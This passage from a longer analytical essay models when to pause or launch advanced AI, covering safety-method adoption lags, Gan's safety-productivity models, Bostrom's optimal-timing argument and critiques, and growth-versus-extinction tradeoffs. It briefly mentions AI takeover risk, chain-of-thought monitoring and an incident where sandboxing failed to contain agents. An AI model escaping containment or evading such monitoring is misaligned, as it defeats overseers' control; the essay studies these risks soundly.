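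Frontier safety policies, in which companies set out how they will keep the risks of their most advanced models acceptable, are an example of a practice spreading between developers. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the first company piloted one in September 2023, and by December 2025 there were twelve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed them against 65 criteria to find out what they commit each company to do. Publishing a policy is much easier than changing how a company trains its models.

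| Method | Starting point | Latest stage | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring at OpenAI | Report of its use, March 2025 | Most deployment settings, November 2026 | 20 months |
| Safety cases at OpenAI | Proposal for frontier AI, October 2024 | Introduced, November 2026 | 25 months |
| Frontier safety policies | First pilot, September 2023 | Twelve companies, by December 2025 | At most 27 months |

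The two methods at OpenAI took longer than Wentworth's 18 months. The safety policies may not have taken that long, because the twelfth could have appeared well before December 2025. But these cases are a poor sample, because methods that developers adopt at once leave less of a record. Most of the developers also saw no emergency at the time. OpenAI tightened its monitoring rules within weeks of the July attack, after more than a year of partial coverage. That seems to support Wentworth's guess that a determined team needs less than six months, and his reader's view that people can shorten the lag by giving it priority. But it would be unwise to rely on another harmless warning to create that priority.

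### When the solution is wrong

Developers who wrongly believe that they have solved alignment may never adopt a real solution. They have no reason to keep looking for one, and if an outsider found it, they might see no need to switch. The lag between finding a real solution and using it then has no upper bound, even if they put the wrong method to use quickly.

Let w be the probability that developers settle on an inadequate method and don't notice before the threshold. If this risk is independent of the dates,

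chance of success = (1 − w) × P(M > 0).

With an 18-month lag and a w of 30%, the chance of success in the standing example falls from 27% to 19%. An extra year then adds 2.6 percentage points instead of 3.7, since it doesn't help people who have stopped looking.

The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats this lag as the central difficulty. Its essay *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* compares aligning artificial superintelligence (ASI) to astronomy, in which scholars believed for many centuries that the Sun goes around the Earth, until Galileo saw moons going around Jupiter through his telescope. Science often reaches the truth by settling on a wrong theory and keeping it until the evidence against it is overwhelming. With superintelligence, that evidence would be an unfriendly AI that kills everyone,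 so nobody would be left to improve the theory.

According to the essay, people could probably solve alignment in a hundred years if they had unlimited retries, but even three hundred years would very likely end in a false consensus if they couldn't see what happens when AI gets radically smarter. If this is right, w in the formula would stay close to 1 however long people delayed the threshold.

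That may be too pessimistic. Galileo's evidence came from a better instrument, and astronomers didn't need a disaster to see that they were wrong. Better tools for looking inside AI systems might expose a false theory of alignment in the same way, although they might not show how a much smarter system would behave. Some mistakes also become apparent below the threshold. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) alone to contain highly capable models. People survived that failure, but it involved agents far weaker than a superintelligence.

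Longer testing can reduce w, but it also lengthens the lag. In the standing example, an extra year of testing lengthens the lag from 18 to 30 months and lowers P(M > 0) from 27% to 23%. If w starts at 30%, the extra year is worthwhile only if it brings w below about 19%. An extra month has to reduce w by only about 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. A short, demanding test is therefore easy to justify, while a long one has to catch a good share of the mistakes that earlier tests missed.

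In a strict deadline model, every system has to be safe, so it is worse for each developer to use a different method, even though this keeps one mistake from affecting them all. If each method has a 30% chance of being inadequate, three developers who share one method have a 70% chance that all their systems are safe. With three independent methods, the chance is only 34%. Variety helps only if one method fails before the threshold, the failure is mild enough for people to recover, and the other developers have a better method that everyone can adopt in time.

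## When nobody knows how productive safety research is

Extra time before dangerous AI arrives helps only if safety research during that time lowers the risk. Safety productivity, meaning how much a given amount of research lowers the risk, is unknown. The August study of automated researchers measured scores on tests of ten known failures, but nobody knows how much better scores lower the chance of an AI takeover.

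A government that wants to slow AI down has to write its rules before anyone knows how productive safety research is. It might promise that the risk of catastrophe will never exceed a certain level in any month. It might also promise that its AI companies will never fall more than a year behind schedule, so that a foreign rival can't overtake them. Both promises are easy to keep if safety research is productive, but if it is weak, keeping the risk down could delay the companies by more than a year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a working paper by the economist Li Gan, works out how productive safety research has to be for a government to keep both promises.

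### The proposals behind the numbers

Most of Gan's inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which proposes four rules that the US government could impose on AI companies:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, for example by making companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which companies would have to publish so that they gain little by disguising capability research as safety;
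- a lag on the models that companies use for AI research, for example by allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier;
- a limit on risk, for example less than 1% existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors with the same access as employees.

The group would use the pause as a stopgap, then choose one of the two middle rules and work toward the risk limit, which it considers the best rule but the hardest to run well. It acknowledges that 1% a month is an enormous risk by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules, for example, allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight-hours.

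The 1% comes from a worked example with three companies at the frontier. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during those months is 75%. Risk limits could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. The group puts China 4 to 8 months behind, but thinks it would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying their models and methods. The group chose the 18 months and the two risks "for the sake of example" and spent less than a week on the proposals.

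### Computing power, knowledge and danger

Gan models those 18 months. At full speed, the lab uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest for customers, as described earlier. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Capability research moves the lab's best model along a scale from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. Better models and more computing power both speed up the research, so the second half of the scale takes only about three months.

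If S is the lab's stock of safety knowledge, then at any moment

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

The hazard is the monthly rate at which catastrophe arrives. It combines the state hazard of having a model in use, h, with the step hazard of training a stronger one, k. The step hazard is a risk per unit of capability gained, so multiplying it by the speed of progress converts it to a monthly rate. Halving the speed leaves the total step hazard unchanged but doubles the time spent exposed to the state hazard, so slowing down raises the total risk unless the lab learns something in the extra time.

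Gan calculates how productive safety research would have to be to produce the 40% figure. The model represents the AI Futures Project's risk limits as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual share. A 75% risk corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, because 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75, and a 40% risk corresponds to 0.511. Reducing the total hazard from 1.386 to 0.511 in a year requires each month of research to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan calls this the fitted productivity and measures other values relative to it.

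The fitted value may be too high because Gan's calculation credits all the improvement to a year of research. In the original proposal, risk limits would also push companies to choose safer designs and withdraw models that misbehave.

It also makes a year of delay worth 35 percentage points, compared with about 4 in the standing example, where a year helps only in near misses. In Gan's model, every extra month of research helps because it lowers the danger of every later AI model.

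### The lowest productivity that could be enough

The most capable model is the hardest to make safe. Without any safety knowledge, its state hazard would be 2.82 a month, which means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. The scenario's limit for the whole industry is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of the three companies. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Safety knowledge has to reduce the hazard by a factor of 2.82/0.0492, or about 57. That takes 5.84 halvings.
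2. A lab that puts all its computing power into safety research learns 2.74 times as fast as usual. At the fitted productivity, each halving then takes 2.94 months.
3. All the halvings together take 5.84 × 2.94 = 17.2 months.
4. The lab has 30 months, which are the 18 months of development at full speed and the 12 months of permitted delay.
5. Research can therefore be less productive than the fitted value, but only down to 17.2/30 = 0.57 of it.

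If productivity is half the fitted value, the halvings take 34.4 months and no plan can satisfy both promises. The table applies the same formula to other cases, changing one input at a time.

| Case | Months of learning needed | Months available | Lowest possible productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's scenario | 17.2 | 30 | 0.57 |
| Risk limit half as high | 20.1 | 30 | 0.67 |
| Only 6 months of delay allowed | 17.2 | 24 | 0.72 |
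| Full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75%, same risk limit | 10.5 | 30 | 0.35 |

Halving the risk limit means the risk must halve once more, which takes only about three months of learning. A government that isn't sure how long it can delay may therefore lose more by overestimating its lead than by choosing a somewhat stricter limit.

The minimum of 0.57 is optimistic because it assumes that the lab spends all its computing power on safety for the whole 30 months. A workable plan also needs computing power for building the models.

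### Learning first, then replaying development

Under Gan's plan, called learn-then-replay, the lab stops capability research for 12 months and puts all its computing power into safety. It then develops the same models in the same order and at the same pace as it would have at full speed, but a year later.

This is possible because the lab's total computing power quadruples in a year. Work that took 50% of the total a year earlier now takes 12.5%, so the lab can repeat its original development and use the other 87.5% for safety.

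This version of the plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value, which is 21% above the theoretical minimum of 0.57. About 3% comes from the lab learning 2.59 times as fast as usual while it develops models, instead of 2.74 times. The rest comes from step hazard, which the minimum doesn't include. In the scenario, step hazard is as large as state hazard at full speed, so the last model is twice as dangerous during development and requires one more halving. Nobody has found a plan that works between 0.57 and 0.69, or shown that none exists.

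At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Gan compares this with the 75% risk at full speed, but that figure is for the fitted productivity. At 0.69, the full-speed risk in the same model would be about 88%. The next table compares all the plans at the fitted productivity.

| Plan | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Risk of catastrophe | Value of AI services lost over five years |
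|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the risk limit | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to 5% for safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then give 40% to safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |
| Learn for 12 months, then give all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |

The last plan gives customers nothing for 30 months. The five-year loss looks modest only because AI services are worth far more in the later years, when the models are better and computing power has grown.

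The last two rows show what better evidence about productivity could save. A government that can rule out productivity values below the fitted value can choose the plan that costs 4.1%. If it can rule out only values below 0.69, it has to pay 13% to be sure of keeping its promises, even if research later turns out to be more productive.

Delay accounts for only part of the fall in risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which uses the same scenario, includes a rule that slows every lab by 12 months but keeps safety research at 5% of computing power, which leaves a 47% risk. Learn-then-replay also takes 12 months, but it reduces the risk to 2% by moving the spare computing power into safety research.

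The risk limit alone does not ensure a low total risk. If the hazard stayed at the limit of 0.0492 a month for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. Learn-then-replay does much better because its hazard stays well below the limit most of the time.

### When a pause is worth taking

In Gan's model, a short pause lowers the total risk if

m × A > w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the total hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard of the current model. The left side is the future danger that a month of learning removes, and the right side is the danger of waiting that month. Damon Binder published a condition of this kind in 2021.

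At the start of the 18 months, with safety research at its usual share, the left side is 0.086 × 1.386 = 0.119 and the right side is 0.002, so a month's pause is clearly worthwhile. The two sides are equal by month 15.9. After that a pause does harm, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little future danger left for new knowledge to reduce. Pausing helps until month 16.7 if the lab moves its capability computing power into safety during the pause, but only until month 14.8 if it gives everything to customers.

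The best time for a 12-month pause is therefore at the start, whereas Bostrom advises pausing late. His argument relies on safety research becoming much more productive once advanced AI exists. When Gan lets productivity triple over the 18 months, an immediate pause is still best. Waiting helps noticeably only if early knowledge also loses half its value as models become more capable. The best pause then starts in month 9.2 and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate one.

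A limit on monthly risk can rule out the best date to start a pause. In that last case, with a limit of 0.15 a month, the lab can keep both promises with a 12-month pause only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If the lab pauses earlier, it gains too little knowledge, and too much of that knowledge fades, to protect the final models. If it pauses later, it has already exceeded the monthly limit.

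### Which rules survive bad luck

Rules that fix the use of computing power also fix the dates of development, so the government knows how much delay it will get but not how much safety. A risk limit fixes the level of safety but leaves the delay uncertain. In Gan's simulation of such a limit, a lab slows down just enough to comply, which takes 12 months of delay at the fitted productivity of safety research, 33 months at half of it and 76 months at a quarter. At either of the lower productivities, a government that had promised at most a year of delay would have to break that promise or loosen the risk limit.

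The next table shows how many percentage points each rule cuts from the 75% risk. Gan adjusts every rule to cause exactly 12 months of delay, except the last, which causes none. A negative number means the rule raises the risk.

| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of it | Productivity triples as AI improves | Half of early knowledge is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 58.6 | 15.3 | 63.2 | 47.2 |
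| Pause, with freed computing power used for safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 55.3 | 41.9 |
| Pause, with all computing power used for customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 13.4 | 9.5 |
| Limit on monthly risk | 10.5 | −24.5 | 65.0 | −1.9 |
| Lag on the models used for AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 | 18.9 | −0.1 |
| More safety research, taken only from customers | 29.1 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 21.3 |

The first two rules lower the risk substantially in every column because they move computing power into safety research early. Depending on the column, the risk limit ranges from the best rule in the table to the worst. It delays development mostly near the end, when the models are most dangerous to keep, so the delay helps only if safety research is productive by then.

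The AI Futures Project favors late delay because it expects smarter AI to make each month of safety work more valuable. The third column supports that view, and the second shows what happens if safety research is simply weak. But the table is somewhat unfair to the group's preferred rule, because Gan's labs comply only by slowing down and doing more safety research, not by switching to safer designs or taking dangerous models out of use.

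If safety research did nothing, minimum shares would raise the risk by 5.4 points and the lag would raise it by 16.8. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the lab then spends less time at the most dangerous levels. This result is fragile because it assumes that developing models twice as fast only doubles the monthly step hazard. If the hazard more than doubles, the pause could raise the risk.

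### How far to trust the numbers

The figures of 0.57 and 0.69 are calculated exactly, but their inputs are guesses. Many people would put the full-speed risk well below 75%. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5–10%. Lowering the full-speed risk doesn't change 0.57 or 0.69 if the government lowers its limit in proportion. If the government keeps the same limit, the promises become much easier to keep, as in the 25% case above. Doubling the full-speed development time to 36 months lowers the two figures to 0.50 and 0.59, but the safest plan then loses 43% of five-year services, because customers get nothing for four of the five years.

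The assumption that knowledge carries over to stronger models matters more. If half of that knowledge is lost, the safest version of learn-then-replay needs 1.07 times the fitted productivity, up from 0.69. Some loss seems likely, since OpenAI's researchers already expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

In the model, research can also keep halving the danger without limit. This leaves out the possibility that research can't remove some of the danger, or that developers settle on a wrong solution. If research could never remove the last 2% of the final model's state hazard, that 2% alone would be 0.056 a month, which is above the scenario's limit and enough to ruin the plan.

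For this working paper, Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and reports having checked all of it. Readers can verify the 0.57 figure by hand, but the simulated risks and service losses are harder to check without running the code.

Another simplification is treating the foreign rival only as a fixed 12-month limit on delay. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a rival that keeps developing AI and adds risk of its own. If both countries race, the global risk is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for a year and uses the freed computing power for safety, the risk falls to 29%, almost as low as if both paused for a year. But the rival catches up after 12 months, so the leader resumes with no lead. The risk limit and the model lag reduce the danger from the leader's own AI but raise the global risk, because they slow the leader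 late in the race and let the rival catch up at high levels of capability.

Those low global figures also depend on the assumption that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. A two-year pause by both countries reduces the risk to 7% under that assumption, but the risk is 79% without it. This is because the rival still has to develop its own AI through the dangerous levels, with safety research that Gan assumes is only half as productive. The 2% and 8% for learn-then-replay do not include this danger.

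Gan's main paper also assumes that labs follow the rules. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three labs instead choose their own speed while competing for a commercial prize. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and the labs don't change their behavior, the risk falls from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the risk falls only to 66%. For the larger productivity improvements that Gan tries, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

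## Delay weighed against the benefits of earlier AI

The labs in Gan's model race for a commercial prize, but people outside the labs may also have good reasons to want advanced AI soon. If aligned AI could cure most diseases or help prevent a nuclear war, earlier AI would save some people who would die during a delay. A deadline model leaves those deaths out. One way to include them is to add a background hazard, the yearly chance of death or extinction from other causes while people wait for AI.

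### When another year is worth the wait

Suppose that people can launch an advanced AI whenever they like. A successful launch ends the background hazard for good, and a failed one kills everyone. Let m be the background hazard and P(t) the chance that a launch in year t succeeds. Things go well only if humanity survives until year t and the launch then succeeds, so the chance of a good outcome is

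W(t) = e^(−mt) × P(t).

This changes at the rate e^(−mt) × (P′ − mP), where P′ is the yearly gain in P. Waiting therefore helps as long as

P′/P > m.

Damon Binder published this condition in 2021. Under it, people should keep waiting as long as the proportional yearly gain in the chance of success exceeds the background hazard. If another year would raise the chance from 50% to 51%, the proportional gain is 2%, so waiting is worthwhile if the hazard is 1% a year but not if it is 3%.

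Now suppose that safety research lowers R, the risk that a launch fails, at a steady continuous rate r. Then P = 1 − R and P′ = rR. The best moment to launch is when rR = m(1 − R), which gives

R = m/(r + m).

If r is 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1%, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 1%. If the background hazard is 1%, they should launch at about 9%. The starting risk affects how long they should wait, but not the level of risk at which they should launch.

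| Background hazard per year | Acceptable risk if AI risk falls 1% a year | If it falls 10% a year | If it falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 2.5% | 71% | 20% | 5% |

Natural disasters alone would justify accepting very little risk from AI. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that nature has less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in a given year. If the chance is that high and AI risk falls 10% a year, the acceptable AI risk is about 0.001%. Anyone who would accept 1% must believe that other human inventions, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, are nearly a thousand times as dangerous as nature.

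The right hazard also depends on who is deciding. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war would launch at a risk of 9%, even if humanity as a whole should wait for 1%. Better safety research could bring such a launch forward. If a new technique cut the risk from 12% to 8%, the government would launch at once instead of about three years later. The launch would be slightly safer, but humanity would lose about three years in which other countries might have persuaded the government to wait.

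In the running example, the chance of success is 33%, and a year's delay raises it by about 4 percentage points, a proportional gain of about 12%. The first year of delay is therefore worthwhile unless the background hazard is above 12% a year, which is far more than any plausible chance of extinction from other causes and more than an average person's chance of dying in a given year. Later years add proportionally less because the chance of success is already higher, so the best delay is finite.

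### A fixed delay or an open-ended wait

In a third of the futures in the running example, the solution would have arrived in time anyway, so a delay of fixed length is wasted. In some others, the solution comes so late that even a long delay isn't enough.

People could do better if they were able to hold AI just below the threshold until they had found and verified a solution. The extra wait would then be A − C years if the solution was late and nothing if it was early. Since the solution is 4 years late on average, with a standard deviation of 8.9 years, the expected wait is

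4 × Φ(4/8.9) + 8.9 × φ(4/8.9) = 5.9 years,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. A fixed delay of 5.9 years would raise the chance of success to only 58%. Waiting for the solution takes the same time on average and always succeeds, provided that a solution always comes, that people recognize it and that nothing else kills them first.

The next table adds the background hazard during the extra years. For comparison, the chance of a good outcome without any delay is 33%.

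| Background hazard per year | Best fixed delay | Chance of a good outcome with that delay | Chance when people wait for the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29 years | 97% | 99% |
| 1% | 20 years | 79% | 94% |
| 2.5% | 15 years | 61% | 87% |

Waiting until the solution is found has the largest advantage when the hazard is high, because it avoids spending dangerous years waiting after the solution exists. The wait averages 5.9 years but varies widely, with a 25% chance of lasting more than 10 years and a 4% chance of lasting more than 20. A government that agreed to wait about six years would often need more time.

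If no solution exists, the wait never ends, and if developers wrongly believe that they have one, it ends too soon. In a strict deadline model, people should still wait indefinitely, since launching without a solution is certain to be fatal. The answer changes if an unsolved launch has some chance, s, of going well. Let λ be the chance that the solution arrives within the next year. Another year of waiting is then worthwhile if

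λ(1 − s) > ms.

If s is 50%, people should wait as long as λ is greater than the background hazard. If s is 90%, as in the survey-based simulation where about a tenth of late solutions were catastrophic, λ must be more than nine times the background hazard. With a hazard of 2.5%, the chance of finding the solution within the year would have to be more than 22.5%, which few researchers would promise.

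### Bostrom's argument for people now alive

The hazard of 2.5% comes from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. It is roughly the yearly chance of death for someone with 40 years left to live, and 40 years is about the world average. Besides the two-phase model, the paper contains a simpler one for finding when a launch would be best for the people alive today. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

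He assumes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country for as long as they lived. That works out at about 1,400 years of remaining life. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the risk that a launch kills everyone, then launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%.

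The 97% says little about when to launch, because a patient who would accept a dangerous operation today may still do better to wait for a safer one. Let m₀ be the death rate before AI (1/40), m₁ the death rate afterwards (1/1,400) and k the continuous rate at which safety research cuts the risk. Expected life is the years lived before the launch, plus 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of both living to see it and surviving it. It is greatest when the risk has fallen to

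R = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀).

This differs from Binder's formula only in m₁, which appears because people still die after a successful launch and because Bostrom counts the years they live while waiting. The waits below are Bostrom's, except the one in the second row of the last column. He printed 14.3 years there, but a reader who rebuilt the model found 31.4, which agrees with the formula.

| Yearly cut in AI risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
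|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. When progress is slow, a year of waiting lowers the risk from AI by less than the risk of dying from other causes that year. When progress is fast, the best plan is to wait until the risk is much lower, but this doesn't take long. For a starting risk of 50%, it is best to launch at once if research cuts the risk by less than about 2.3% a year. The longest optimal wait is 9.6 years, when research cuts the risk by about 8% a year.

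The assumed length of life after AI has little effect on the best time to launch. Some readers objected that Bostrom could as easily have chosen a million years as 1,400, and that the longer figure would make people want to launch at once. But with a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, a million years shortens the best wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1, because a longer future increases both the benefit of reaching it soon and the loss if launching too early ruins it.

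Bostrom also tries other ways of valuing extra years. If people care 3% less about each later year of life, the wait in that example lengthens to 11.3 years. If life after AI is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. If people also value extra years less the more of them they already have, the wait rises to 8.4 years, with a 21% risk at launch. These choices matter more when research is slow. With 1% yearly progress and the same starting risk, the best plan in the basic model is to launch at once, but if people care 3% less about each later year, it is to wait 29 years.

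People of different ages should also disagree about when to launch. By the same formula, with a 50% risk falling 10% a year, someone with 10 years left to live should want a launch in about 4 months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom adds that poor and miserable people have less to lose and more to gain from a gamble. If the worst off get extra moral weight, the best launch date is therefore earlier than the average person would choose.

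### What critics reply

Bostrom presents this as an analysis of one moral view and doesn't recommend a policy. Many of his readers objected to the view itself. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that it counts the well-being of existing people but not what they want. Many of them want humanity to continue after their deaths, and few would accept a large chance of extinction in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, and argues that it roughly cancels out because the old and the young care about each other. But that argument covers only people alive today.

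Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. This objection would remain even if every number in the model were right. A patient can refuse surgery, but an AI launch would put everyone at risk, including people who object to it. Haggstrom doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first.

In discussion of the paper, one critic argued that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to risk humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. The model's break-even test does rule out gambles with less than about a 3% chance of success. But if there were no hope of making the gamble safer, a 5% chance of living for 1,400 years would justify a 95% chance of extinction under the model. Most people would find that monstrous, which suggests that they don't fully accept this reasoning.

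Bostrom answered that he doesn't hold this view either. He thinks it may deserve some weight in a mixture of moral views, and that governments act more as if they serve existing citizens than everyone who might ever live. As a counterexample, the critic pointed to rules for storing nuclear waste over centuries. Another reader sided with Bostrom, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people who were asked directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad. This is weak evidence about how much risk people would accept, since none of it comes from people choosing between a longer life and the survival of humanity.

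Bostrom's short waits become much longer if people accept even a modest sacrifice for later generations. One reader calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make the launch safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best selfish plan is to wait 8 months, which gives each person a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that would let them wait 11 years, which would cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 6% and still leave them a life expectancy of more than 1,000 years.

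Other critics accepted the moral view but questioned the alternatives Bostrom compared. He notes that people could wait much longer if medicine slowed aging without superintelligence, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. If medicine cut the death rate by 90%, the wait given by the formula would rise from 9.4 years to about 32. Several readers also mentioned cryonics, the freezing of bodies or brains in the hope of later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a reason to wait, but noted that longevity research has been slow and that very few people have chosen to be frozen.

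The benefits might also go to only a few people. If the rich kept the new medicine for themselves, average life expectancy might hardly rise. If it rose only from 40 years to 60, the acceptable risk at 10% yearly progress would fall from 19% to 6%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% would double to about 19 years. One reader feared that whoever controlled the AI might enslave everyone else, which would be worse than death and make an early launch even less attractive.

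If the best plan today is to wait three years before launching, the best plan next year will be to wait two, because safety research lowers the risk in the meantime while the level of risk at which people should launch stays the same. This answers a reader's worry that the calculation would give three years again next year and the launch would never come. Endless postponement is a real danger only if priorities shift as the date approaches, as when each new group of decision-makers extends a moratorium.

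### Counting everyone who might ever live

Bostrom's earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It takes an impersonal view, which counts future generations as well as people alive today. In Bostrom's summary, even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile on that view if they reduce the risk of existential catastrophe.

As a rough calculation, suppose that a successful launch leads to a billion years of civilization, each as valuable as the last. Each year of delay then loses a billionth of the total value. If delay raised the chance of success from 33% to 34%, it would be worth waiting almost 30 million years.

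However, this assumes that nothing else could destroy humanity in the meantime. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the same point is worth a wait of only 30 years. Even a very valuable future doesn't justify an endless delay, because other disasters could destroy it too. The impersonal view therefore leads back to Binder's condition, with m as the chance of extinction rather than the chance that an individual dies. This means using the first row of the earlier table instead of the last, so if AI risk falls 10% a year, the acceptable risk is 1% instead of 20%.

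The billion-year figure may also be too optimistic. According to Harris's *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad finds that the case for reducing existential risk is weaker when the risk is high. If humanity faced a 1% chance of extinction every year forever, surviving the arrival of AI would give it only about another century on average. The stakes are astronomical only if the yearly risk eventually falls to almost zero. People who expect aligned AI to make the world that safe have a strong reason to get the launch right, but also some reason not to postpone it forever.

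### How much risk economic growth can justify

Economists have asked a similar question about income instead of lifespan. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) summarizes a paper in which Charles Jones imagines an AI that people can run for as many years as they like. While it runs, consumption (what people spend on goods and services) grows at a rate g and humanity faces a yearly extinction risk of δ. People then switch it off and keep the higher income.

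If they run it for T years, the chance of survival is e^(−δT). Consumption, c, grows by a factor of e^(gT), and each person gets u(c) of well-being a year. The best T maximizes

e^(−δT) × u(c).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/δ,

where u′ is the extra well-being from a little more consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Surveys in the United States put it at about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and each extra dollar matters less. If AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, people should run it until a year of life is worth 30 times their yearly consumption.

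How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra income adds less to well-being as income rises. Each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being if γ is 1, while well-being approaches an upper limit if γ is 2 or 3. The table applies Jones's rule to an AI that brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
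|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2% instead, g/δ would be 5, which is less than the 6 that a year of life is already worth, so nobody should switch this AI on, whichever value of γ they prefer. When γ is 2, even infinite wealth would only raise the well-being of a year from 6 units to 7 in this setup, so people should accept at most a 14% chance of extinction to get it. When γ is 1, well-being has no ceiling, so infinite wealth would justify any risk below 100%.

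People should accept much more risk if AI saves lives as well as making people richer. Extra years of healthy life lose value more slowly than extra wealth does, and on a view that adds up everyone's well-being, an extra person counts in full. In Jones's model, population growth caused by AI therefore offsets extinction risk one for one, so if AI raises the population by 0.5% a year, a 1% yearly risk counts as only 0.5%. This helps explain why Bostrom's acceptable risks are so high, since nearly all the benefit in his basic model is longer life.

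Jones's simple version has no growth without AI and no safety research, and Houlden adds both. If the economy grows 2% a year without AI, people have less reason to take the risk, and in the most affected case the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. Houlden then tests a six-month pause before running an AI that brings 30% growth, where the pause cuts the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause can raise the value of the future by as much as 3.3%, but in most cases it lowers that value slightly, by about 0.4% in some. It is worthwhile only if extra income stays valuable as people get richer and either people care a lot about the future or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%.

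In another test, people choose how long to pause, and each year of pausing lowers the AI's later risk by 10% or 20%. The published table seemed to show that a pause was rarely worthwhile. Houlden corrected it in August 2025 because the code had sometimes chosen a plan that was better than similar plans but not the best overall. With the corrected code, some pause is optimal in more cases, so the original table isn't good evidence against pausing.

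Jones and Houlden treat the danger as accruing for as long as AI is running, like the state hazard in Gan's model. In a deadline model, by contrast, switching the AI off after 4.5 years wouldn't help if the first day had been fatal.

### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people who are concerned about humanity's survival should usually want faster technological progress. If the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology, then doubling the speed of progress halves the time humanity spends at each level, and so halves the risk each level contributes.

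For example, suppose that technology has to pass through a dangerous period before the world becomes safe. If the period lasts 50 years with a hazard of 1% a year, humanity has a 61% chance of surviving it. At double speed it lasts 25 years, and the chance rises to 78%. If the world never becomes safe, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. In both cases, faster progress doesn't lower the long-run chance of survival, even if it makes the next few years more dangerous.

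They add that richer societies tend to spend more on safety. As people's income rises, they lose less by giving up some of it and have more to protect. The hazard can therefore rise at first and fall later, even if every new technology is dangerous in itself. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and pollution in growing economies sometimes follows one. If the hazard follows such a curve, faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

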